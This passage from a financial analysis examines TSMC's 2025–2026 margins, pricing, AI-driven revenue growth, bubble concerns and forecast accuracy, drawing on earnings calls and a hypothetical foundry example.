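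Old machines help the profit margin only if customers still want the chips they make. Sunny Lin, an analyst at the bank UBS, pointed out on the January call that a TSMC node's revenue used to peak in the second or third year of mass production, but nodes now earn more in the fourth or even fifth. Wei explained that second and third waves of customers now follow the first. N5 still brought in 35% of wafer revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025, more than any other node.

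The other reason is that much of TSMC's new equipment was not yet ready for use, so its depreciation had not started. The value of the company's property, plant and equipment grew 14% in 2025, while depreciation and amortisation grew only 4%. Part of the low depreciation is therefore temporary, and TSMC expected depreciation to rise again in 2026 as it started up N2.

TSMC can also use older machines to make newer chips. It converts part of its N5 capacity to N3 and uses equipment at older nodes for some of the work on more advanced ones. Suppose a fifth of Harbour's machines stand idle because orders for its older wafer have dropped, while customers are waiting for a newer wafer that sells for US$7,000. Converting the idle machines costs US$20 million and adds US$4 million a year to depreciation, but it lets Harbour sell 20,000 more wafers a year for US$140 million. New machines for the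 same number of wafers would cost at least US$100 million and might need a new building, which takes years. If the old machines were busy, Harbour would gain much less, because each new wafer would replace an old one.

The revenue figures for each node fit this account. N3 revenue rose about 25% between the third and fourth quarters, while N5 revenue fell about 4%. However, new N3 machines or seasonal demand for new phones could produce the same pattern, and TSMC hasn't said how much N5 capacity it has converted.

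"Cost improvement" is the hardest of Huang's reasons to check, because it covers any saving that TSMC makes. As one example, Wei said that TSMC uses AI in its own factories and that a productivity gain of 1% or 2% is "free to TSMC". If 2% more output cost nothing extra, gross margin would rise by about 0.7 points. If depreciation stayed the same but the extra wafers needed the usual materials and labour, the gain would be 0.3 points. Such small improvements could plausibly add up to the 0.7 to 1.0 points that lower production costs contributed in the fourth quarter.

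Later results suggest that currency was not the only cause of these gains. TSMC (2026) reported a gross margin of 66.2% for the first quarter of 2026 and gave the same three reasons for the increase. The margin rose again in the second quarter, to 67.7% (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Huang credited cost improvement and slightly higher utilisation, and no longer listed the exchange rate as a reason.

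### How much came from higher prices

On the January call, Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete Research, estimated that TSMC's average price per wafer had risen by around 20% in 2025, for the second year in a row, and asked whether this was "the new normal". Wei called it a tough question and passed it to Huang. Huang said that the average price rises because each new node costs more than the last, but that in recent years the benefit from pricing had been "just enough to cover the inflation cost" of tools, materials and labour.

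Simpson and Huang were partly talking about different things. Simpson's 20% is an average over all wafers, and he said some of it came from the growing share of advanced nodes. Huang was talking about what higher prices add to profit. Judging between them requires knowing how much more customers paid for the same wafer.

A rough estimate is possible. Without packaging, revenue per wafer rose 14% in 2025, which is already well below 20%. The next step is to take out the change in mix. Advanced technologies went from 69% of wafer revenue to 74%, and the effect on the average depends on how much more an advanced wafer costs than an older one. TSMC doesn't publish this, so the table tries three values:

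| Price of an advanced wafer compared with an older one | Increase explained by the mix | Increase left for prices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7% | 7% |
| 5 times | 10% | 4% |
| 10 times | 13% | 1% |

The figures in the last column are more likely too high than too low, because the calculation treats all advanced wafers alike and ignores the shift from N7 to the more expensive N3. Higher prices for advanced wafers would also raise their share of revenue, which causes a small error in the other direction, but a 5% price rise would have moved that share only from 69% to 70%. On average, customers paid perhaps 1–7% more for the same wafer in 2025, far less than 20%.

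That doesn't prove Huang right. Production costs were only 44% of revenue in 2024, so a 4% price rise would cover a 9% increase in every production cost. TSMC wrote in its 2025 annual report that it did not believe inflation had materially affected its results so far. If inflation was small, price rises that only matched it must have been small too. But inflation may have been considerable, and TSMC may have called it immaterial because higher prices had made up for it.

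The annual report supports Huang on one point. It lists higher average selling prices as a reason for revenue growth but not for gross profit growth, which it attributes to utilisation and cost improvement. But this is TSMC's own explanation, and the company has a motive to play down its price rises. Simpson noted that TSMC usually negotiates prices with customers around the time of the January call.

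Costs per wafer are a more independent test. In New Taiwan dollars, revenue per wafer rose 13% in 2025. Depreciation per wafer fell about 11% because TSMC spread it over more wafers, while other production costs per wafer, such as materials, labour and electricity, rose about 17%. (The last two figures assume that production's share of depreciation was the same in 2024 as in 2025.) These other costs rose faster than revenue per wafer, as one would expect if higher prices did little more than cover them. But advanced wafers and packaging also need more materials and labour, so some of the 17% rise came from a change in product mix rather than inflation.

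TSMC's gross margin rose 3.8 points in 2025. With no inflation, a 1% price rise would have accounted for about 0.4 points of that, and a 7% rise for nearly 3 points. Narrowing the 1–7% range would require wafer numbers or prices for each node, and TSMC publishes neither.

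## Judging how much of the growth came from AI

Most news reports put TSMC's growth in 2025 down to AI. TSMC publishes two figures that help test this, but neither measures AI exactly. HPC, which brought in 55% of fourth-quarter revenue, is too broad because it also includes chips for PCs and, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results* notes, game consoles. Revenue from AI accelerators, a "high-teens" percentage of the 2025 total, is too narrow because it leaves out other chips that AI data centres need.

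### What TSMC counts as AI

On the January call, TSMC gave the accelerators' share of 2025 revenue only as "high-teens percent". If that means 17–19%, accelerators brought in US$21–23 billion. HPC as a whole brought in about US$70 billion, so accelerators made up less than a third of it.

Jeff Su, TSMC's head of investor relations, repeated the company's definition of an AI accelerator in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It covers three kinds of chip, provided that they go into data centres to train AI models or run them:

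- GPUs, the graphics processors that Nvidia and others have adapted for AI
- ASICs, which are chips designed for a single task, in this case AI
- the controllers that manage stacks of high-bandwidth memory

The definition leaves out CPUs, the general-purpose processors that coordinate the work of a server. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, asked in April whether TSMC would include them. Wei replied that TSMC can't tell a CPU for an AI server from one for an ordinary server. The definition also leaves out networking chips, although Wei had said in January that AI was driving their sales too. It also excludes the power-management chips that AI data centres use in large numbers.

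TSMC's revenue rose by US$32.3 billion in 2025. How much of that came from accelerators depends on how fast their sales grew, so the table tries three rates:

| Growth in accelerator revenue, 2025 | Increase (US$ billion) | Share of TSMC's growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.3 | 23% |
| 75% | 9.4 | 29% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 34% |

The first rate is slightly below TSMC's forecast average for 2024 to 2029, and growth is often fastest in the early years. So by TSMC's definition, accelerators probably supplied a quarter to a third of the growth.

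AI's real contribution was probably larger. HPC revenue rose by about US$24.5 billion, far more than accelerators alone can explain. At the growth rates in the table, the rest of HPC must have grown by 39–55%. Ordinary PCs and servers are unlikely to account for that, because Wei said in January that markets outside AI had recovered only mildly in 2025. Much of the remaining growth must have come from CPUs and networking chips for AI data centres, or perhaps from packaging, which TSMC's definition doesn't mention.

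Sales to the largest customer also suggest that the accelerator figure is too low. TSMC's audited accounts show that sales to Customer A, presumably Nvidia, more than doubled from NT$352.3 billion to NT$727.0 billion. The increase equals 41% of TSMC's total growth. Customer A bought about US$23.4 billion of products, at least as much as TSMC's accelerator revenue from all customers. Since other companies buy accelerators too, a good part of Customer A's purchases must fall outside the accelerator definition. Nvidia also sells CPUs, networking chips and graphics cards for games.

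If nearly all of Customer A's extra purchases went into AI data centres, AI accounted for at least two-fifths of TSMC's growth in 2025. HPC's 78% share of the growth is a rough upper limit on AI's share.

### How the period changes the answer

That 78% compares the whole of 2025 with the whole of 2024. Other periods give very different results:

| | Rise in revenue (NT$ billion) | From HPC | From smartphones |
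|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 against Q3 2025 | 56 | 23 (40%) | 33 (58%) |
| Q4 2025 against Q4 2024 | 178 | 115 (65%) | 31 (17%) |
| 2025 against 2024 | 915 | 716 (78%) | 106 (12%) |

The first row can be worked out from the quarterly management report. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was NT$989.9 billion. HPC was 57% of that, or NT$564 billion, and grew 4% in the fourth quarter, adding about NT$23 billion. Smartphone chips were 30%, or NT$297 billion, and grew 11%, adding about NT$33 billion. Based on the latest quarter alone, one could fairly say that phones contributed more to growth than AI.

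For small changes in HPC revenue, the published growth rates are more reliable than the revenue shares, which TSMC rounds to whole percentages. Subtracting 57% of third-quarter revenue from 55% of fourth-quarter revenue gives an HPC increase of only NT$11 billion. A single percentage point is worth about NT$10 billion, so the rounding error can be as large as the increase. Full-year figures don't have this problem, because the audited accounts list exact amounts.

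Phones did well in the second half of 2025 for seasonal reasons. TSMC's smartphone revenue had already risen 19% in the third quarter, which Tom's Hardware attributes mainly to the launch of the iPhone 17. HPC revenue hardly grew in US dollars in either the third or the fourth quarter. Its 4% rise in the fourth quarter was in New Taiwan dollars, against which the US dollar gained 3.7% over the same period.

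Two flat quarters could mean that demand for AI chips had levelled off, or that TSMC had no more capacity to sell. In the first quarter of 2026, HPC revenue rose 20% while smartphone revenue fell 11%. This supports the second explanation, because the two categories use many of the same production lines.

HPC's contribution to growth rises to about two-thirds when the comparison is with the fourth quarter of 2024. It is higher still for the full year, because HPC grew 48% over the whole year but only about 25% in the fourth quarter. The full-year comparison is the best one for judging AI's role in 2025, although it hides this slowdown.

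Revenue by region is less useful because TSMC mainly assigns revenue to the country where a customer has its headquarters, wherever the chips end up. US customers accounted for 74% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 and 92% of its growth, while sales to Chinese customers fell by about 1%. But Apple and Nvidia are both US companies, so the regional figures can't show how much of the growth came from AI rather than phones.

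### Wei's evidence that the demand is real

JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan asked the first question on TSMC's January call, noting widespread concern in financial markets about an AI bubble. In such a bubble, companies would be buying far more chips than the eventual income from AI could justify. *TSMC’s strong outlook fires up hopes of sustained AI boom* (Wu and Savov, 2026) mentions the same concern and puts planned spending on AI data centres at more than US$1 trillion.

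Wei answered, "I'm also very nervous about it." TSMC was about to spend more than US$50 billion in a year, and careless spending on that scale would be a disaster for the company. So he had spent three or four months talking to TSMC's customers and to their customers, mainly the cloud companies that own the data centres. Some cloud companies had also contacted TSMC directly, asking for more capacity.

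Wei said the cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses grow and bringing financial returns. His one example was a company that said AI had improved its social media software and brought in more users. He also said AI had raised productivity in TSMC's own factories. Wei didn't publish the cloud companies' evidence, so outsiders can't tell how large the returns were or whether they covered the cost of the chips.

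He also checked the cloud companies' finances and found that the companies were "very rich", more so than TSMC. Their wealth makes unpaid bills and sudden cancellations less likely, but it doesn't show that AI pays for itself. A company with large profits from advertising or online shopping can afford to lose money on AI for years, and can also decide to stop spending on it.

Laura Chen, an analyst at Citigroup, asked whether there would be enough electricity for the new data centres. Without it, chips could sit unused and orders would eventually fall. Wei had put the same question to a cloud company, which replied that it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. TSMC had also looked into the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems, and had found no problem so far.

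The answer about electricity is only partly convincing. Plans made five or six years before January 2026 would date from 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT set off the current boom, so they can hardly have covered all of today's demand. On the July call Hariharan raised delays to data centres again. Wei said that TSMC was checking the buildings, their locations and the racks to make sure its chips did not end up in storage. *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看* (黃, 2026) reports that by October TSMC was sending its own teams to look at construction. These visits depend less than Wei's other checks on what customers choose to tell TSMC.

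### Reasons for doubt

Wei's sources have an interest in the answer. If a cloud company exaggerates its needs and TSMC builds too many factories, the cloud company gets plentiful chips and TSMC pays for the idle machines. TSMC also wants its shareholders to approve of its spending. But because it would bear much of the loss from overbuilding, it has a strong reason to question what its customers tell it.

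Customers could make their requests more credible by paying in advance, but the amounts they had paid fell in 2025. Payments to reserve capacity dropped by about a third, and TSMC's contract liabilities, which are mostly advance payments for goods it has yet to deliver, fell from NT$89.4 billion to NT$50.0 billion. The fall may only mean that older agreements were ending, since TSMC refunds capacity payments or deducts them from bills once a customer has met the agreed terms, so it doesn't prove that demand was weak. But the accounts don't show customers paying more in advance to match their larger requests.

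TSMC could also publish the assumptions behind its AI forecast. On the January call, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked how many tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) and how many gigawatts of data centres the forecast assumed. Wei gave no figures, saying he had lost track of tokens because each new generation of chips can process so many more. He repeated that wafers, not power, were the limit.

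#### Orders that add up to too much

Customers can also overstate demand without lying. Suppose AI companies will need 60,000 of Harbour Chips' wafers next year, and three chip designers are competing for their business. Each designer expects to win half the market and asks Harbour for 30,000 wafers. The requests add up to 90,000, which is 30,000 more than the AI companies will need. A shortage can inflate requests further. A designer that expects to receive only two-thirds of its order may ask for 45,000 wafers to get 30,000.

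Wei described the first problem in July. He believed every customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives have to be ambitious. TSMC therefore compares the sum of its customers' requests with its own estimate of the whole market. Wei admitted the resulting judgement might be wrong.

Over-ordering also makes it hard to measure the shortage. Robert Sanders, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, said in July that he and his colleagues assumed demand for the newest nodes was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true gap was larger. Wei said only that it was "very big". In the example, if Harbour can make 60,000 wafers, requests exceed its capacity by 50% even though there is no shortage.

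#### A few large buyers

The audited accounts show how much TSMC depends on its largest customers:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer A, share of revenue | 12% | 19% |
| Customer B, share of revenue | 22% | 17% |
| Both together | 34% | 36% |
| Ten largest customers, share of money owed to TSMC at year end | 93% | 84% |

The two largest customers' combined share of revenue rose only slightly in 2025. But the largest customer presumably changed from Apple, whose phone sales are fairly steady from year to year, to Nvidia, whose purchases had doubled in a year and could also fall quickly. If Customer A's purchases had returned to their 2024 level, TSMC would have lost about 10% of its 2025 revenue and a larger share of its profit.

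Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research said in July that TSMC's dependence on its top five customers was becoming greater than ever. Wei wasn't concerned, and said that the AI industry had many new companies, some of them growing very fast. The last row of the table gives him some support, although money owed on a single day is a poor guide to a year's sales. New customers would also offer little protection against a general fall in AI spending, because it would affect all of them.

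Fontanelli's second question was about who pays for the chips. He noted that some of TSMC's direct customers were investing in the companies that create AI demand, or lending to them. Suppose a chip designer invests US$1 billion in an AI start-up, which spends the money on that designer's chips. TSMC gets a real order and real payment, but the money came from the chip designer rather than from people paying to use AI. If the investments stop, those orders stop too. Wei replied that TSMC itself doesn't make such arrangements. That answered Fontanelli's question, but Wei didn't say how much of TSMC's revenue depends on its customers' investments.

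#### How long it can last

Chip sales have usually risen and fallen in cycles, and Hariharan pointed out in January that this upswing had already lasted a little longer than usual. Wei said he did not know whether the industry could have three, four or five good years in a row, but that AI looked "endless" to him and TSMC's technology would serve it well in any case.

By July Wei was more specific. He expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but wasn't sure whether it would dip along the way. A dip can be expensive for a foundry even if the long-term forecast is right, because the capacity it is paying for now could open during the dip.

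The sceptics therefore mainly question how reliable the evidence is. None of these analysts produced figures showing that AI demand was false. But Wei gave stronger evidence that customers wanted the chips and could pay for them than that the chips would earn back their cost, and whether there is a bubble depends on those returns.

### Phones, PCs and Intel

TSMC also faced risks outside AI, including one caused by the AI boom. Memory makers had prioritized the high-bandwidth memory used with AI accelerators, which left less ordinary memory for phones and PCs and pushed up its price. Wu and Savov cite a Macquarie forecast that smartphone sales would fall 11.6% in 2026.

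Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley and Arthur Lai of Macquarie both asked about this on TSMC's January call. Wei expected hardly any growth in the number of phones and PCs sold, but "no impact" on TSMC. TSMC mostly supplies chips for expensive phones, whose buyers care less about the price of memory. This is compatible with Macquarie's forecast if the fall is mainly in cheap phones. Even if TSMC's smartphone revenue had fallen by the same 11.6%, its total revenue would have fallen by only about 3.4%.

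Wei's tone changed during the year. In April he saw a slightly softer market for phones and PCs, and in July he said that rising component prices were hurting consumer products. TSMC's smartphone revenue was about US$9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with US$9.9 billion a year earlier. The 11% growth of 2025 had ended, but the feared collapse didn't happen. Because chips on newer nodes cost more, flat revenue may also mean that TSMC sold fewer phone chips.

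Chan's other concern in January was Intel, which makes its own processors and wants to manufacture chips for other companies too. He mentioned the US president's praise for Intel's progress and a possible partnership with Nvidia and Apple, TSMC's two most important customers. Wei said that money alone doesn't make a foundry competitive. A customer needs two to three years to design a product for a new process, then another one to two years to reach full production. These lead times give TSMC some short-term protection, but Intel could still win orders for products due at the end of the decade.

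Competitors made some progress in 2026. On TSMC's April call, Shi noted that Samsung was making an AI chip called the LPU for Nvidia, and Hariharan asked about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for his own chip factory. Hariharan suspected that customers were looking elsewhere mostly because TSMC's capacity was tight. In July, analysts asked about a packaging technology from Intel, and Wei welcomed it. TSMC's shortage of packaging was holding back its customers, so packaging by Intel would let TSMC sell more wafers.

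If Hariharan is right, the interest in Intel and Samsung is a sign that demand exceeds what TSMC can supply. It also raises the risk of a later surplus, because each foundry may expand to serve the same customers.

### What happened in 2026

HPC's share of revenue rose in each of the first three quarters of 2026. The amounts in the table are TSMC's US-dollar revenue multiplied by the rounded shares, so they are approximate:

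| | HPC share | HPC revenue (US$ billion) | Smartphone share | Smartphone revenue (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 57% | 18.9 | 30% | 9.9 |
| Q4 2025 | 55% | 18.6 | 32% | 10.8 |
| Q1 2026 | 61% | 21.9 | 26% | 9.3 |
| Q2 2026 | 66% | 26.5 | 22% | 8.8 |
| Q3 2026 | 68% | 31.8 | 21% | 9.8 |

The third-quarter shares come from 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026), an AI-generated report on a Chinese financial news site. HPC revenue was about two-thirds higher than a year earlier and accounted for roughly 95% of TSMC's growth over that year. The flat second half of 2025 was therefore not the start of a decline.

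TSMC didn't update the accelerators' share of revenue on its April or July calls. When Chan asked in July about their expected growth, Wei said only that it was "stronger and stronger and stronger". The definition was also becoming less useful for measuring growth from AI, because it leaves out CPUs. Agentic AI systems, which carry out tasks in many steps, need more CPUs alongside the accelerators, and TSMC said this was reviving demand for CPUs in AI data centres.

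These results are evidence against the most pessimistic view in January, that orders might soon disappear. Customers took delivery of far more chips than in 2025, and the expected shortage continued. The results are much weaker evidence for or against a bubble. TSMC records a sale when a cloud company's supplier receives the chips, whether or not the data centre ever earns back their cost. Over-ordering would also produce record sales at first, and sales would fall only when customers had more chips than they could use.

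金融界 reports that Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large, but that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow. He remained confident about AI. But 黃 reports that TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027 because of the uncertain world economy and the effect of expensive memory on consumer products.

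## Judging the sales and margin forecasts for 2026

TSMC's forecasts of 15 January 2026 reflect its view of AI demand. For the first quarter, it forecast revenue of US$34.6–35.8 billion, a gross margin of 63–65% and an operating margin of 54–56%, assuming an exchange rate of NT$31.6 to the US dollar. For 2026 as a year, it forecast sales growth of "close to 30%" in US dollars but gave no margin forecast. It also forecast growth rates for the five years to 2029 and gave a long-run target for gross margin.

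### What the January guidance implied

Growth of 30% would take TSMC's revenue from US$122.4 billion in 2025 to US$159.1 billion in 2026. The midpoint of the first-quarter guidance was US$35.2 billion, 38% more than revenue a year earlier. That left US$123.9 billion for the other three quarters, 28% more than in the same quarters of 2025, so TSMC expected its year-on-year growth to slow.

To grow 30% in 2026, revenue still had to rise by about 8% a quarter during the year, slightly less than the average of 10% during 2025. If it had stayed at US$35.2 billion a quarter, it would have grown only 15% for the year. The forecast cannot be called too cautious on these figures alone.

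On the January call, C.C. Wei compared the 30% with growth of 14% for "foundry 2.0", TSMC's name for its broad definition of the industry. TSMC's lead over its rivals is much wider than the gap between those two figures, because TSMC itself accounts for about 40% of the industry. If TSMC grows 30% and the whole industry grows 14%, everyone else grows only about 3%. The same calculation for 2025, when the industry grew 16% and TSMC 35.9%, gives about 6% for everyone else.

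The midpoint of the gross margin forecast, 64%, was 1.7 points above the fourth-quarter result. Wendell Huang attributed the expected rise to lower costs and fuller factories, partly offset by the cost of factories abroad. He didn't mention the exchange rate, but TSMC had assumed one 1.9% more favourable than the fourth quarter's. By the company's own rules of thumb, that adds 0.6–0.8 points to the margin, more than a third of the forecast rise.

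### Results for the first three quarters

TSMC issues new guidance for revenue and margins every three months. The table compares each forecast for 2026 with the result:

| | Guidance | Result | Compared with the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First quarter** | | | |
| Revenue (US$ billion) | 34.6–35.8 | 35.9 | +2.0% |
| Gross margin | 63–65% | 66.2% | +2.2 points |
| Operating margin | 54–56% | 58.1% | +3.1 points |
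| **Second quarter** | | | |
| Revenue (US$ billion) | 39.0–40.2 | 40.2 | +1.5% |
| Gross margin | 65.5–67.5% | 67.7% | +1.2 points |
| Operating margin | 56.5–58.5% | 60.3% | +2.8 points |
| **Third quarter** | | | |
| Revenue (US$ billion) | 44.6–45.8 | 46.7 | +3.4% |
| Gross margin | 65–67% | 66.4% | +0.4 points |
| Operating margin | 56–58% | 58.7% | +1.7 points |

Seven of the nine results were above the top of TSMC's forecast range. Second-quarter revenue was at the top, and only the third-quarter gross margin fell inside. Exchange rates don't explain these results, because the average rate in each quarter was within about NT$0.1 of the one TSMC had assumed. Huang said on the April call that the first-quarter margin had beaten the forecast mainly because TSMC's factories were fuller than expected and it had saved more on costs.

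The operating margin beat the midpoint of its forecast by more than the gross margin did in every quarter, because research, sales and administration costs took a smaller share of revenue than TSMC's forecasts implied. The midpoints implied 9% each time, and the actual share was about 8%. In the third quarter, this was the only reason the operating margin ended above its forecast range. TSMC had overestimated the share by even more in the fourth quarter of 2025. Its guidance for the fourth quarter of 2026 implies 8.5%, which corrects part of the error.

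TSMC doesn't forecast net profit, which can move for reasons unrelated to making chips. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned NT$27.25 per share, including NT$2.24 that it attributed to gains on its shares in Vanguard, a smaller Taiwanese foundry. Earnings per share rose 8% to NT$29.43 in the third quarter, or 18% if the Vanguard gains are excluded from the second-quarter figure.

TSMC's third-quarter net profit was NT$763.1 billion, 4.3% above the FactSet consensus of NT$731.8 billion given in Morningstar's *AI Demand Extends TSMC's Record Earnings Streak* (2026), a Dow Jones report. In January TSMC had beaten the FactSet average by 8.6%, so analysts' profit forecasts were still too low but getting closer.

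Third-quarter revenue rose 50.9% year on year in New Taiwan dollars but 41.2% in US dollars, according to *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026). Gross margin rose 6.9 points over the same period. The exchange rate probably accounted for two to three of those points, since the US dollar rose from NT$29.91 to NT$31.98.

### What was expected to lower the margin

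In January Huang said that the start of N2 production and the growing number of factories outside Taiwan would lower the gross margin during 2026. TSMC calls this effect dilution. It occurs whenever a company adds business less profitable than what it already has.

Suppose Harbour Chips has a full factory and makes a gross profit of US$300 million on revenue of US$500 million. It opens a line for a new kind of wafer, which brings in US$50 million in its first year and costs US$45 million to run. Harbour is better off because its gross profit rises to US$305 million, even though its gross margin falls from 60% to 55.5%.

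#### Starting N2

A new node has a low margin at first because its machines start depreciating before they produce much, and early wafers tend to contain more faulty chips. Huang expected N2 to start lowering TSMC's margin in the second half of 2026 and to lower the full-year margin by 2–3 percentage points. In July he put the full-year reduction at 3–4 points.

The July figure sounds worse than the January forecast because it covers only the second half. If the fourth quarter meets its guidance, the second half will bring in about 57% of the year's revenue, so a drag of 3–4 points over those six months equals 1.7–2.3 points over the whole year. N2 may also have lowered the margin slightly in the second quarter, when it already supplied 3% of wafer revenue. The drag therefore stayed near the lower end of TSMC's January forecast.

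N2's share of wafer revenue reached 8% in the third quarter, and TSMC attributed most of the fall in gross margin from 67.7% to 66.4% to N2. If N2 lowered the margin by the 3–4 points that Huang had forecast for the quarter, its own gross margin must have been roughly 20–30%, compared with about 70% for the rest of TSMC's sales. N2 should become more profitable as volumes grow. N3 went through the same stage, and in April Huang expected N3's margin to reach the company average in the second half of 2026, almost four years after production began.

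#### Factories abroad

TSMC's factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany have higher costs than those in Taiwan. In January Huang repeated a forecast that starting them up would cost 2–3 points of gross margin in the early years and 3–4 points later. So far the cost has been lower, at 1–2 points for 2025 according to VectorShift's machine-made summary of the October 2025 call. Huang expected it to be close to 2 points for 2026, according to a transcript of the October call in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. He gave TSMC's larger size and its savings as the reasons.

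The drag on the margin is measured as a percentage of total revenue, so if the factories abroad cost TSMC the same amount while its total sales grow 44%, the drag shrinks by almost a third. This effect won't protect the margin for long. In July TSMC announced another US$100 billion of investment in Arizona, and in October Huang still forecast a drag of 3–4 points for the next several years as more US factories start up.

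#### Why the margin rose anyway

The two factors together lowered the third-quarter margin by roughly 5–6 points; without them, it would have been about 72%. The actual margin was still higher than in January because sales grew much faster than some of TSMC's largest costs.

Depreciation is the clearest example. Huang had forecast that it would rise by a high-teens percentage in 2026. In 2025 the depreciation in TSMC's production costs equalled 16.7% of revenue. If it rises 18%, that share falls to about 15.2% with sales growth of 30%, and to about 13.7% with sales growth of 44%. So the unexpected sales added perhaps 1.5 percentage points to the margin through depreciation alone, if depreciation rose as forecast.

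In April, Huang warned that events in the Middle East were likely to raise the prices of certain chemicals and gases, though it was too early to say by how much. The risk had little visible effect on the margin, which rose in the second quarter, and he left it off his list of influences in July.

### From 30% to 44%

TSMC raised its growth forecast for 2026 on each of the next three calls. The last column of the table shows the average revenue TSMC would have needed in each quarter for which it had not yet given guidance:

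| | Forecast growth | Implied 2026 revenue (US$ billion) | Needed per remaining quarter (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | close to 30% | about 159 | 41.3 |
| April | above 30% | more than 159 | more than 41.8 |
| July | slightly above 40% | more than 171 | more than 50.1 |
| October | about 44% | about 176 | none left |

The October forecast of 44% growth, also reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), follows almost entirely from sales to date and the fourth-quarter guidance. TSMC's revenue for the first nine months was US$122.8 billion, already slightly more than in all of 2025. Adding the midpoint of the fourth-quarter guidance (US$53.3 billion, from a range of US$52.3–54.3 billion) gives US$176.1 billion for the year, or growth of 43.9%. The bottom of the range would still give 43%. The January forecast was therefore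 about US$17 billion too low, or 11% of the sales it implied.

Part of this was foreseeable in April, when TSMC forecast second-quarter revenue of about US$39.6 billion, up 10% from the first quarter. It would then have needed to average only US$41.8 billion a quarter for the rest of the year to reach 30% growth, so "above 30%" was really a minimum. When Sunny Lin of UBS asked how far above 30% growth might go, Wei told her that TSMC would have a more precise number in July.

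By October investors had learned to expect an increase. Morningstar said in a report published a few hours before Focus Taiwan's that "slightly above 40%" already looked conservative. The fourth-quarter guidance was still a surprise. 张 puts the market's forecast at US$50.35 billion, and TSMC's new midpoint was 6% higher. The market's forecast was almost exactly what the July growth forecast implied, so the analysts' average, as with net profit in January, seems to have been derived from TSMC's own guidance.

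#### Where the extra sales came from

The additional US$17 billion can't have come from factories that TSMC decided to build in 2026. Wei had said in January that the year's capital spending would add almost nothing to that year's output. Until new factories opened, he was relying on getting more wafers out of the existing ones.

TSMC hasn't said how much of the extra revenue came from selling more wafers, a more expensive mix of wafers or higher prices, but each node's share of revenue shows which products grew. N3 brought in 33% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 23% a year earlier, according to 张 and TSMC. Since total revenue grew 41%, revenue from N3 wafers must have roughly doubled. N3 supplied more than half of TSMC's growth over that year and N2 about a quarter. N5 revenue rose only slightly, as one would expect if TSMC was converting N5 machines to make N3 wafers.

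TSMC's January forecast was too low partly because the company underestimated how much revenue it could get from its own factories, which it knows far more about than any analyst does. Demand alone doesn't explain the error, because customers already wanted more chips than TSMC could make, as Wei said at the time.

### The forecasts to 2029

TSMC also raised its long-range forecasts in January. It expected total revenue growth to "approach" a compound annual rate of 25% in US dollars between 2024 and 2029. Revenue was US$90.1 billion in 2024, so five years of 25% growth would roughly triple it to about US$275 billion.

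The rate is less demanding than it sounds because the early years were so strong. Revenue grew 35.9% in 2025. With growth of 30% in 2026, TSMC would have needed only 20% a year in the remaining three years, and with growth of 44% it needs 16%.

If TSMC's quarterly revenue stayed at the US$53.3 billion it has forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026, its 2027 sales would be US$213 billion, up 21%. Reaching US$275 billion in 2029 would then take growth of under 14% a year. Either TSMC expects a sharp slowdown or the 25% CAGR forecast is out of date. If sales grew 20% a year after 2026, as the January forecasts implied, revenue in 2029 would be about US$305 billion and the CAGR nearly 28%.

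A CAGR also doesn't show how growth varies from year to year. TSMC's revenue could fall 10% in 2027 and still reach US$275 billion in 2029 if it grew 32% in both 2028 and 2029. The long-range forecast would be correct, but TSMC's new factories would have been half-empty for a year.

#### AI accelerators

For AI accelerators, TSMC forecast a CAGR approaching the mid-to-high fifties percent over the same five years. At 57%, revenue multiplies by 9.5. To turn this into money one needs the revenue in 2024, and on the January call TSMC gave the accelerators' share only for 2025, when they brought in about US$22 billion. The table works back to 2024 from three possible growth rates for 2025, and then forward to 2029:

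| Accelerator growth in 2025 | Revenue in 2024 (US$ billion) | Revenue in 2029 (US$ billion) | Share of US$275 billion | Yearly growth left for all other sales, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.7 | 140 | 51% | 8% |
| 75% | 12.6 | 120 | 44% | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 105 | 38% | 14% |

By 2029, accelerators would bring in between two-fifths and half of TSMC's revenue and supply 54–77% of its growth after 2025, compared with a quarter to a third of its growth in 2025. The 25% forecast depends heavily on the accelerator forecast. If accelerator sales grew 30% a year from 2025 and everything else grew at the 11% in the middle row, TSMC's revenue in 2029 would be about US$218 billion, a CAGR of 19%. Since TSMC has already had two very good years, that would mean growth of only 7% a year after 2026.

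TSMC has become more optimistic but less precise about accelerator growth since January. In April Wei said the growth rate was moving towards the "higher 50s". In July he gave no number, saying only that growth would be stronger than before, and kept the 25% growth rate for total revenue. The prepared remarks in October contained no new long-range rate either.

Because TSMC says so little, outsiders have little to check. A forecast of "stronger" is almost impossible to prove wrong, unlike one of 57% a year. TSMC's definition of accelerators also leaves out CPUs, so its total sales for AI data centres could grow faster than the forecast even if accelerator sales fell short of it.

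### Why the margin target is only 56%

In January, TSMC raised its long-run gross margin target from 53% to "56% and higher through the cycle". The new target was more than six points below the fourth-quarter margin when Huang announced it, and by the third quarter of 2026 the gap was more than ten points.

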